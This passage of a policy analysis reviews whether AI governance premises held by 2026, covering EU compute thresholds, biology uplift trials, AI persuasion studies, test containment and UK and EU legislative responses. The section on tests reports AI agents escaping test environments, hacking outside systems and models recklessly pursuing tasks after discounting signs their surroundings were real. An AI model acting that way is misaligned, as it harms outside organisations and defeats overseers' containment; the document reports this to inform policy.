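Suppose, for illustration, that *c* is 0.01. The risk then cannot exceed 1%, even if the model would certainly try and the safeguards would certainly fail, so the company needs to know little about *m* or *s*. If *c* rises to 0.5 in a later model, keeping the risk below 1% requires *m* × *s* to be below 0.02. The company would then need strong evidence about the model's aims and its own safeguards, which METR found to be lacking. A rise in *c* alone could therefore make the estimate wrong, even if the model's aims did not change and the safeguards did not weaken.

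By the four checks, limited capability is the premise, and METR's conclusion plainly depends on it. Anthropic had addressed this problem in a 2025 pilot report by arguing that its finding on sabotage also applied to future models within a specified scope. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes that condition. A model outside the scope needs a new argument, much as an aircraft approval is void after certain listed changes.

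A finding can become outdated quickly. Anthropic's report of 14 August covered models up to 15 July, and METR's review followed on 20 October. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 in the meantime. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz had already criticised the cut-off date because the field was moving so fast. According to ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), the company was by then developing its systems twice as quickly as a year earlier.

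METR's findings on automated research, in which AI systems improve AI, changed in a similar way over the year. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk from Opus 4.6 and weaker models was very low. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that the catastrophic risk from the July models had been low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

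METR had much wider access to Anthropic's private data for the November review. The accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), omits most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic removed it on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR was free to disclose that material had been cut and to give its overall conclusions. Outsiders can therefore learn that there may have been an early warning, but they cannot examine most of the evidence for it.

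## 2024 to 2026: did new capabilities overturn earlier analyses?

A company's risk report covers named models up to a stated date, so readers can tell when it is out of date. Many of the beliefs behind AI policy have no stated scope or date. Since 2023, people making or debating policy have assumed that a certain amount of training compute identifies the leading models, that chatbots add little to a novice's chances of making a biological weapon, that AI persuades no better than people do, and that a model under test can't harm anyone outside the test. These assumptions were all reasonable when people adopted them. There is now newer evidence on each, and it is mixed.

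### Compute thresholds

When EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP in December 2023, only a handful of leading models exceeded it. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates that OpenAI used about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train GPT-4 and that Google used about 5 × 10^25 for Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The AI Act's presumption that a model above the threshold matches the most advanced ones was roughly true at the time.

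A fixed compute threshold cannot stay at the frontier for long, because developers keep enlarging their biggest training runs. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) puts this growth at 4.6 times a year. Even at four times a year, the largest training run in 2026 would use 64 times as much compute as a threshold set at the frontier in 2023. Grok-3, which xAI released in February 2025, used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, or 46 times the 10^25 FLOP threshold.

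By about the middle of 2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold and another 22 that might be. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 by the end of 2028, but warned that such counts do not translate directly into the number of models the Act covers. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, for the news service MLex, that tens of models would probably cross the threshold in the coming months, though by Epoch AI's estimates tens already had.

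The threshold now covers many models that are far from the frontier. It also misses some capable ones, because developers have learned to get more capability from each operation. Epoch AI sometimes estimates a model's training compute from its test scores, and checks the method on models whose compute it knows. The scores of Qwen-2.5 72B suggested 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the threshold, but its developer had used only 7.9 × 10^24. The method is typically off by a factor of about two, so this case proves little, but it shows how a model can perform like those above the threshold while staying below it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes other ways to do this, including training a small model on a larger one's outputs and fine-tuning an existing model, which typically takes less than 1% of the compute used in its original training.

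Inference compute falls outside the figure altogether. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for how much that leaves out. Earlier research had suggested that ten times more inference compute improves performance about as much as three to ten times more training compute. Ord takes a value in between:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

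A model trained with 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold, might use 10,000 times more compute on a problem, an increase of four orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Its effective scale would then be 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8, so it would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 FLOP.

Ord cautions against relying too heavily on the formula. Extra inference helps most with problems that have checkable answers, such as mathematics and programming, and many techniques stop helping after a point. But developers were quickly raising that limit. OpenAI had already shown that its o3 model could make use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

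If the threshold also counted inference compute, the same model could exceed it on a hard proof but not on a simple request, because whoever runs the model decides how long it computes for each task. Ord points out that compute thresholds were meant to regulate dangerous objects, whereas a threshold that included inference would depend on how people use them. That would reopen the choice between regulating models and regulating uses, which the EU thought it had settled in 2023. Ord instead suggests a second, lower threshold for models that developers have trained to benefit from long inference, though this gives up some of the clarity that made compute attractive. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) doubts that the Act's existing wording, which refers to compute used for training, could cover reasoning models without considerable stretching.

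### A review without a decision

People began asking the Commission early on to change the threshold. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher figure to spare their own companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio also supported revising it and giving developers a way to rebut the presumption. The Commission planned to brief member states that September. In October its research centre published a study by Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, that proposed regular review periods and continuing assessment by regulators and expert groups.

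LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) describes an internal note that lists a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for 2026. In April, Bertuzzi reported that the Commission had still not committed to an update. On 2 August, the Commission gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models, with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. The delay is notable because the threshold is about the easiest part of the Act to fix. It is a single number that hardly anyone defends, and changing it doesn't require a vote in Parliament.

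Raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP would fix only half the problem, and only for about 20 months if training compute keeps growing fourfold a year. It would also exempt some of the efficient models most likely to be unusually capable for their size. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission should designate ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10^24 FLOP, under its power to classify individual models. A regulator would have to lower the threshold tenfold to catch ESM3 by compute alone, and that would also capture many harmless models.

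The underlying disagreement is about the threshold's purpose. The Act defines the capabilities of concern by comparison with the most advanced models, which implies a threshold that rises as those models improve. But a model that could help somebody attack a power grid does not become safer because another developer has built a better one. If the danger depends on what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with others, the threshold should rise only when evidence shows that models below the new level are safe, and cheaper training might be a reason to lower it.

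In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended using training compute to choose which models deserve further scrutiny. Defenders of compute thresholds never claimed that compute measures danger precisely. It gives early notice, outsiders can verify it, and a company that can afford a huge training run can usually afford to comply with the law. Heim and Koessler also acknowledged that the measure would become less useful if the link between compute and capability weakened. *Beyond Training* (September 2026) describes a similar view emerging among researchers, that training compute is a useful pre-screen but not a regulatory regime in itself.

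The figure of 10^25 depended on a premise that has since failed. The decision to place extra duties on the most capable models did not depend on that premise, since regulators can identify those models in other ways. To repair the rule, regulators need a regularly updated number to decide whom to examine and capability tests to decide who bears the duties. In practice, officials tend to rely on the number for both decisions. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* predicted that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" implies, because it gives officials a definite answer about which models to evaluate.

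### Help with biological weapons

In January 2024 the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, published a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest in which teams acting as attackers planned a biological attack. Some teams had a language model and the internet, and others had only the internet. The study found no statistically significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. It used models from 2023 or earlier and tested only the planning of an attack.

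Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied the question in a laboratory. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 77 participants to have access to AI models and the internet, and the other 76 to have the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone worked without a teacher on tasks chosen to represent the skills that worry biosecurity experts. Those judging the results did not know which group a sample came from.

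Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because videos show hand movements.

Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. So few people in either group succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. On partial progress, the AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial probably rules out a very large effect but not a moderate one, so people who cite it as proof that AI gives no help are overreading it.

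The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, all with their safety classifiers switched off. The study added GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 four days before the end. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate, and say that newer tools and more practised users could do better. They published it in February 2026, six months after the last session, when Anthropic had already assessed Claude Opus 4.6.

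The results are very different for work done at a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), also from February, compared novices with and without AI on biology problems that need no laboratory. AI raised their accuracy from about 5% to over 17%, often to around the level of human experts, although one long-form test showed no gain. This makes it hard to keep assuming that models add little to the part of the work that consists of finding and using information, though it does not directly refute RAND's 2024 study, which used different tasks.

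The earlier finding about hands-on work held through August 2025, the latest date for which anyone has measured it. In September 2026, Anthropic decided to treat Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached its lower threshold for weapons. That decision is a company's judgement about safeguards and does not replace a laboratory trial with novices.

The check on dependence is less worrying here than the check on the premise. Anthropic adopted its safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, so neither a null nor a positive result from a small trial would have changed that decision. People who opposed new rules for lack of evidence, as Lofgren did in 2024, do depend on such results for their case, so they need the trial repeated at least as much as their opponents do. A repeat trial would have to be bigger, or start with easier tasks, to detect a moderate effect, and faster reporting would also help.

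### Persuasion

Early AI systems were, on average, no more persuasive than human communicators, and those that faced professional debaters were less persuasive than their opponents. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reviews that research and reports results that overturn it.

Four experiments included nearly 19,000 text conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted with either an AI model or a human persuader, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved opinion 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Coaching the debaters for eight hours with a tool built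 around the AI that had outperformed them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

In the fourth experiment, people could give some or all of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence and AI raised it by 21.3 pence, more than three times as much.

AI's advantage seems to come from volume. When Hackenburg and colleagues forced it to write messages as short and as slowly as a debater's, the coached debaters drew level. Unrestricted, it made about 37 checkable claims in a conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. The number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of *accurate* claims, and people were almost completely unable to tell when a partner had been feeding them false ones. A rule against tailoring political messages to individuals would therefore miss much of what makes these systems persuasive. (Studies of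 tailoring itself conflict, as *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports.)

Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

In November, *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested a different fear, that a company could secretly bias its chatbot and change what millions of users believe. The researchers built a chatbot, gave people four weeks to get used to it, and then randomly divided 3,160 American voters into groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary chatbot, and some of them finished with a single conversation in which a chatbot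 openly tried to change their minds.

| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| 95% confidence interval | −1.6 to 3.7 | 16.9 to 24.9 |
| Shift on a three-question scale, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |

The 1-point shift is not distinguishable from zero, although the more sensitive three-question scale showed a small effect. The models were DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

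Velez and colleagues explain the gap mainly by lack of opportunity. They paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and chose a topic, basic income, that touches on jobs, money and AI itself. Even so, only a third of the treated group had encountered any mention of it after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story and conversation suggestions to the site, and the share reached 60% by the end of the study.

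Rarity can't be the whole explanation, though. If the people who never saw a mention didn't change their opinions at all, the opinions of those who did see one shifted by about 0.034 / 0.6 = 0.057 standard deviations, which is still about a sixth of the effect of one open conversation. A remark in a chat about household budgets persuades much less than ten minutes of argument. In a side experiment, the researchers paid people to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and opinion shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, roughly five times the effect of the hidden campaign on basic income.

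The two studies cover different circumstances but agree that AI is very good at persuading people once a persuasive conversation has started. Such conversations are rare outside paid studies, and people notice when a chatbot starts them unasked, as Grok did in 2025 with claims about South Africa. This is reassuring about hidden bias in everyday assistants, at least over eight weeks on one low-profile issue, but much less so about political campaigns, fundraisers or scammers, who contact people in order to persuade them.

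OpenAI's removal of persuasion from its framework in 2025 did not depend on the old finding, and the new results don't reach the framework's former Critical level. Among people who initially opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. The difference is large, but about half of those who talked to AI were still unpersuaded. Any rule or risk assessment that takes a skilled human as the upper limit on persuasiveness has failed.

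### Tests as a safe place to fail

Almost everyone in the debate over evidence wanted more testing before release. That proposal assumes that a model's failures during a test affect only the test, but in 2026 several affected outside systems. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face. By September, Anthropic, Google and Meta had also confirmed that their models had entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. An assessment Anthropic published that month described four incidents in which testers had told its models they were in a simulation, but a set-up mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

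Anthropic's incidents involved human error in configuring a test, but the same mistake with a model from 2023 would probably have led to nothing, because the model could not have broken into anything. People had relied on both the isolation of the test and the weakness of the model. Lapses in isolation did little harm while models were weak.

Testing before release is still worth doing, because otherwise developers would discover a model's abilities only after customers have it. Rules that start at release, however, depend on the model staying contained until then. The EU's duties for general-purpose models don't cover prototypes, and OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development only at its Critical level. A model below that level can therefore do damage in a test before either set of protections applies. Victims may still have claims under ordinary law afterward.

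A fairly narrow repair would deal with most of this. Before a test begins, someone other than its designers could confirm that it is isolated, and someone with the power to stop it could monitor it while it runs. Developers could also be required to report any escape, a gap Onwurah asked the UK minister about. However, a test with no realistic network to explore reveals less about how a model would behave on a real one, so testers will always be tempted to allow a little more access. A checklist for testers also would not settle whether duties should begin with training or internal use for models strong enough to do serious harm from inside a laboratory.

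### Which analyses lasted

| Earlier analysis | Verdict | Newest models in the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP identifies the leading models | Failed; a first filter based on compute can survive with regular updates | Models released up to about mid-2025 |
| AI adds little to novices' planning and information work in biology | Doubtful; computer-based tasks now show a large gain | RAND's models dated from 2023 or earlier |
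| AI adds little to novices' laboratory work | Held for mid-2025 models, though a moderate effect is possible | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| AI persuades no better than skilled people | Failed for text conversations | GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20 |
| A model under test can't harm outsiders | Failed | Models tested in mid-2026 |

None of the biology or persuasion experiments covers Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the strongest public models of December 2026. The laboratory result needs an expiry date far more than the debating result does, because a finding that AI cannot do something holds only for the models and users studied. A finding that AI can do something usually still holds for later models, which are seldom weaker. AI's win over the debaters is therefore unlikely to reverse unless developers deliberately train models to persuade less.

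The weak effect of hidden persuasion fits neither pattern because it depends more on what people talk to models about than on what the models can do. If voters began asking chatbots for political advice, researchers would need to measure the effect again, even if the models had not improved.

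## 2025 to 2026: governments and parliaments return to the foundations

Researchers can repeat an experiment whenever a stronger model appears, but legislators reopen a statute less often, and usually because people are having trouble applying it. The EU amended its AI Act for that reason in 2026, before its duties for high-risk systems had taken effect.

### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

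The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties by 16 months for the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and exam marking. Makers of AI for regulated products such as medical devices got an extra year. The Parliament adopted the amendments on 16 June 2026 and the Council on 29 June. They took effect on 27 July, three days after publication in the EU's Official Journal and six days before the Annex III duties were due to start.

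| Duty or review | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk duties for listed uses (Annex III) | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for AI in regulated products (Annex I) | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Marking AI-made content, for systems already on sale by August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| New bans on AI-made sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |
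| Commission's wider evaluation (Article 112) | 2 August 2028 | Unchanged |
| Commission's report on the whole Act (Article 112) | 2 August 2029 | Unchanged |

The case for delaying the Act's high-risk requirements was practical. The requirements are broad, and lawmakers had expected companies to meet them by following detailed technical standards. But the standards were late, and countries were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. Without the standards, a company selling hiring software would have had to work out for itself how accurate its software needed to be, and could have been fined if it guessed wrong.

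By the four checks, this was a narrow fix. The start date depended on the premise that standards and authorities would exist by August 2026. That premise failed, so lawmakers moved the date. Their reasoning did not concern what AI systems can do. The recitals do not mention the compute threshold for general-purpose models, although it had stopped identifying the leading ones.

Some effects of the delay will continue after it ends. Under Article 111, the high-risk duties don't apply to a system that went on sale before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. Selling a single unit before that date exempts later copies of the same model. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without meeting the requirements, if its maker doesn't significantly change the design. Systems meant for public authorities must still comply by August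 2030. The exemption existed before the delay, but it now covers another 16 months of products. It will matter less for software that changes often.

Lawmakers did not amend Article 112, so the Commission's reviews keep their original dates, although the duties they assess will start later. Under the original timetable, the Commission would have had two years' experience of the Annex III duties before its August 2028 evaluation. It will now have eight months, and the duties for regulated products begin on the day the evaluation is due. The European Court of Auditors found that the Commission usually finishes such reviews late, and a delay in this case would give it more evidence.

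### A ban based on foreseeable use

The Omnibus also reopened the Act's list of banned practices. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has prohibited AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their consent. The recitals cite the spread of "nudification" apps since the Act's adoption and the Commission's duty under Article 112 to keep the list under review. That duty gave lawmakers a reason to return to the list, whether or not an annual review prompted the ban.

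A provider may not sell a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards when the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result. Safeguards could include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering its output and acting on reports of misuse. A business or public body that uses a system breaks the rule only if its purpose is to make the material. Developers may still build models with the technical ability to generate realistic nudity, because the ban on providers applies to putting a system on the market or into service.

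The rule on foreseeable results departs from the Commission's 2021 approach, which built the Act around intended purpose. A general image generator isn't intended for abuse, so a rule based only on intended purpose would miss it. Its provider must now anticipate what users will do. ALLAI had asked for much the same approach to the high-risk list five years earlier.

Elsewhere in the same law, the EU relied more heavily on intended purpose. AI that serves as a "safety component" of a regulated product can count as high-risk. The new definition, which the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) marks up in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, treats a component as having a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce danger. Being part of a dangerous machine does not give a convenience feature a safety function, but the feature still counts as a safety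 component if its failure would endanger people. Lawmakers thus kept the principle of intended purpose while making an exception for a harm it plainly failed to cover.

One new provision is close to the event-based triggers used in aviation. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge of some systems, including most of those that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model. If a company under investigation offers commitments to comply, the Office can make them binding and close the case. It can reopen the case without waiting for a scheduled review if there is "a material change in any of the facts" behind its decision, or if the company breaks its commitments or supplied misleading information. But this trigger applies only to a single company's case, and the Act has no similar trigger for revisiting its own premises.

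### Time bought, and what to do with it

The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, called the changes "more cosmetic than real" and wrote that the EU had only gained time. Raposo thinks the Act overregulates and requires too much of high-risk systems, and delaying the requirements does not lighten them. People who think the Act requires too little could make the same complaint about the delay, since the Act will still classify most systems by intended purpose in December 2027.

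The word "cosmetic" understates the new bans and the AI Office's new powers. The criticism of the delay is stronger. Waiting has option value only if someone learns something in the meantime, and the recitals are mostly about work on standards and guidance, with no mention of a study of whether the high-risk categories still fit the products on sale. The EU needed the extra time to finish applying its 2021 design, but it didn't ask anyone to use that time to test the design.

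On 16 November 2026, the European Commission's scientific and ethics advisers issued a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, which the Ethics Advice Mechanism published. They argued that AI poses distinctive problems for public policy and that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice". They also advised against compromising existing legislation and called for effective enforcement of the AI Act. These positions are compatible if later rules build on the present law as a minimum.

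The advisers would let lower-risk applications advance faster and require stronger testing, human oversight and safeguards for deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse. The Commission already weighs autonomy and reversibility, but only for uses within Annex III's eight areas. A general-purpose agent that can spend money or delete files might fall outside those areas and still be very hard to stop. Sorting deployments by how much damage they could do before anyone intervened would cover such an agent. Regulators would then need to know how a system behaves in practice, which is much harder to establish than its provider's stated purpose.

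That is probably why the advisers also want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European bodies that develop them. They recommend continuous monitoring, incident reports and learning from near misses. Their statement is not binding. It calls for regulation to evolve with the technology but does not specify a date or event that would start a review.

### Two British reports, nine weeks apart

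The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Its settled approach is for existing regulators to apply existing laws to AI. The leading developers also cooperate voluntarily with the government's AI Security Institute, which tests their models. In July 2024 the government promised legislation for the developers of the most powerful models, but it has not introduced a bill. In autumn 2026, two parliamentary committees told the government to introduce one, for different reasons.

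The Joint Committee on Human Rights opened its inquiry in July 2025, held ten evidence sessions and received more than 70 written submissions. Its report of 14 September 2026 began with harms to particular groups and traced them back through the supply chain. The committee's summary of the findings, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), explains that UK laws apply mainly when somebody deploys a system. An employer may therefore be held responsible for a flawed tool that it could not inspect or repair. Regulators have no power to test a system before its release or to keep a dangerous one off the market.

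The committee's main recommendation was an AI bill that would sort systems by risk, with a single independent regulator to enforce it. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could supply or deploy them, and every company in the supply chain would have to take care appropriate to its role. People would have a right to know when a system that significantly affected them was in use. The committee also wanted stronger rules on automated decisions, because a "human in the loop" is not necessarily meaningfully involved.

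Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* that a committee of MPs and peers made 20 recommendations. The committee would keep broad principles in the statute and put the details in codes of practice, which officials can update faster. This is a sensible way to avoid entrenching detailed rules, as long as the principles stay sound. After a public consultation on the exact list, the committee would also ban subliminal techniques, software that infers people's emotions, and misuse of profiling or biometric data.

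Although the committee's inquiry began with deepfakes, prisons and workplace software, its bill would also prohibit the development of very powerful AI systems that risk widespread and very serious harm, including systems able to evade effective human control. Its examples are artificial general intelligence, which would match people across almost all mental work, and superintelligence, which would far exceed them. This prohibition is stricter than any rule for frontier developers in the EU's AI Act.

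The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee began with frontier AI. On 13 October it heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic describe the safety concerns that had led them to leave, then put their evidence to representatives of four leading developers. In its report, published about five weeks later on 18 November, the committee argued that AI will spread through the economy only if people trust it, and that recent incidents had damaged that trust, including cases of AI agents breaking out of tests and getting into government systems.

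The committee identified ten gaps in the UK's rules. The table lists each gap next to the closest finding or proposal from the Joint Committee on Human Rights.

| Gap identified in November | Closest match in the September report |
|---|---|
| No definitions of acceptable harm or risk thresholds | Levels of risk, with a consultation on what to ban |
| No legal right of access to models | A finding that regulators cannot test systems before release |
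| No independent verification of safety claims | No separate section |
| Weak controls on training, containment and use inside companies | No separate section |
| No duty to produce evidence of safety before release | Approval in advance for high-risk systems |
| No compulsory incident reports | No separate section |
| No power to restrict or halt deployment | A regulator able to take systems off the market |
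| Weak safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse | No separate section |
| Inadequate liability and redress | Duties along the supply chain and better routes to redress |
| Weak protection for whistleblowers | No separate section |

An irreversible release usually means publishing a model's weights. Anybody can then copy the model, remove its safeguards and keep using it even if the developer later regrets the release. The committee noted that Chinese developers in particular were releasing more models this way, and that the models' low cost would probably speed up their adoption.

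To close the gaps, the committee proposed five approaches and doubted that any would be enough alone:

- targeted laws and regulations for known risks;
- a statutory duty on AI developers to prevent harm;
- a framework of digital rights, with protections and remedies;
- criminal penalties for misusing models to do harm;
- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety.

Combining criminal penalties with a duty to prevent harm makes sense because each has gaps. A criminal penalty may deter a fraudster, but it does nothing about an agent that escapes a test when nobody meant it to. A duty to prevent harm could cover the escape, but it would be hard to enforce against a foreign company that has already published its model.

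### Agreement and omissions

Both committees rejected the settled British approach. They wanted Parliament to legislate, place duties on developers as well as on the businesses that deploy their systems, and give public authorities power to intervene before a product reaches customers. This supports the view Andrea Miotti and others put to Canadian MPs in January, that documented harms and frontier risks have common causes and can share some remedies. The support is not conclusive, because both committees were asking what existing law fails to cover, and an inquiry framed that way is likely to find gaps.

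Each committee's omissions follow from its starting point. The human rights committee had no separate section on the security of tests, open release or whistleblowers, which matter most when a model could do damage before anyone deploys it. The business committee gave digital rights about two pages and had no separate section on discrimination, face recognition or automated decisions. The September report offers much more help to a person whom software has wrongly flagged for dismissal.

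The two reports also depend on each other. Nobody could enforce the human rights committee's ban on uncontrollable systems without a test for when a system can evade control, and the first of the ten gaps the business committee lists is that the UK has no agreed risk thresholds. Setting them would raise the same difficulties that Anthropic and OpenAI have had with their own.

Neither committee's report has a section on how Parliament should later review the law the committee wanted. This is surprising, because both reports emphasise the speed of change.

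### An inquiry that stays open

The human rights committee acknowledged that "no report can keep pace" with AI and said it might return to the subject, but it set no date. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee built review into its inquiry. According to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the inquiry will remain open after individual reports appear. Members will track their recommendations, return to unanswered questions and issue separate calls for evidence on specific subjects.

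The November report dealt mainly with what the government should do at home in the short and medium term. On the same day, the committee asked for evidence on how the UK could help secure a global convention on AI safety and security in 2027, when it holds the G20 presidency. The committee left the later stages of its work open so that it could respond to events, whereas the US Copyright Office, which had also divided its work on AI into parts, chose its three subjects in advance.

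The business committee reported in five weeks, so it could use the summer's incidents while ministers were still deciding what to do. The human rights committee took 14 months and had stopped taking evidence before what it called "many high-profile developments". But the business committee could examine less in five weeks, and the later stages may need to correct some of its conclusions.

It makes sense for the committee to put domestic measures first, because its own Parliament can pass them. But most leading developers are American or Chinese and, as the committee pointed out, beyond the UK's legal reach. Controlling the irreversible release of powerful open models therefore depends most on the last stage, an international convention. The committee reduced this problem, but did not remove it, by starting to collect evidence on a convention immediately.

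Nobody can compel the committee to carry out its plan. Its membership may change, and a general election would dissolve it. McCray and colleagues found many cases in American regulation where nobody could show that a promised review had happened. Still, an inquiry that publicly tracks its recommendations makes inaction easier to notice, and it needs no new legislation.

### The government's reply so far

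Ministers have been slow to decide how to intervene. On 23 September, the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to Liam Byrne, chair of the business committee, that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Two weeks later, Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that the government was struggling to agree how far rules should go and which risks they should address. At the October hearing, senior officials admitted that the government had not decided how or when to act.

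The government had until 14 November to answer the human rights committee. It missed the deadline, according to the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), from campaigners and academics to the Prime Minister. They feared that the government's approach "systematically overlooks the human rights implications" of AI. A reply to the business committee is due in January under the two-month convention.

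The Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, gave a partial answer on 30 November, before a committee of the chairs of other committees. He quoted a letter he had just received from the AI Security Institute. The institute wrote that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this seemed to be speeding up development. Its experts were "highly uncertain" but believed that AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. Burnham added that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

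Burnham proposed four principles for an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to reach during the G20 presidency:

1. People can control AI systems, notice when they go wrong and intervene.
2. Developers tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly.
3. Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
4. AI serves good purposes and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

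In the transcript *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, Byrne (2026) remarks that these principles echo many of those in his committee's report. They do correspond to several of the ten gaps, notably those on incident reports and independent checks, but the gaps were mostly missing legal powers, while the principles are aims for a negotiation. In *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*, the Prime Minister's Office (2026) announced a new cabinet committee on AI, which Burnham will chair, and £500 million in the Budget for work such as testing models and strengthening cyber defences, but no AI bill. Burnham asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help, so the choice between voluntary agreement and statute, which Chi Onwurah had raised with Narayan in September, remains open.

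The government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require providers of essential services to report serious computer attacks within 24 hours. After an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions that Burnham suspected AI tools had enabled, ministers also plan an amendment committing them to review whether the rules should cover government services. These measures would protect possible victims without changing developers' duties. Better defences are useful regardless of who builds the model, as Narayanan and Kapoor argued, but they do little for people harmed by biased software.

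The timing also bears on the argument about distraction. Twelve days after the business committee reported, Burnham endorsed principles resembling its own. The human rights committee had reported nine weeks earlier and was still waiting for a reply. Hoes and Gilardi's experiments could not show how governments divide their attention, but in this case frontier risk got the quicker response. One case proves little, especially since the institute's letter and the cyberattack had made frontier risk urgent. But the human rights committee's wait is the kind of neglect that Gebru and colleagues warned of in 2023.

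### Washington

In the United States, the White House is using voluntary commitments to change who checks AI developers' safety work. Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

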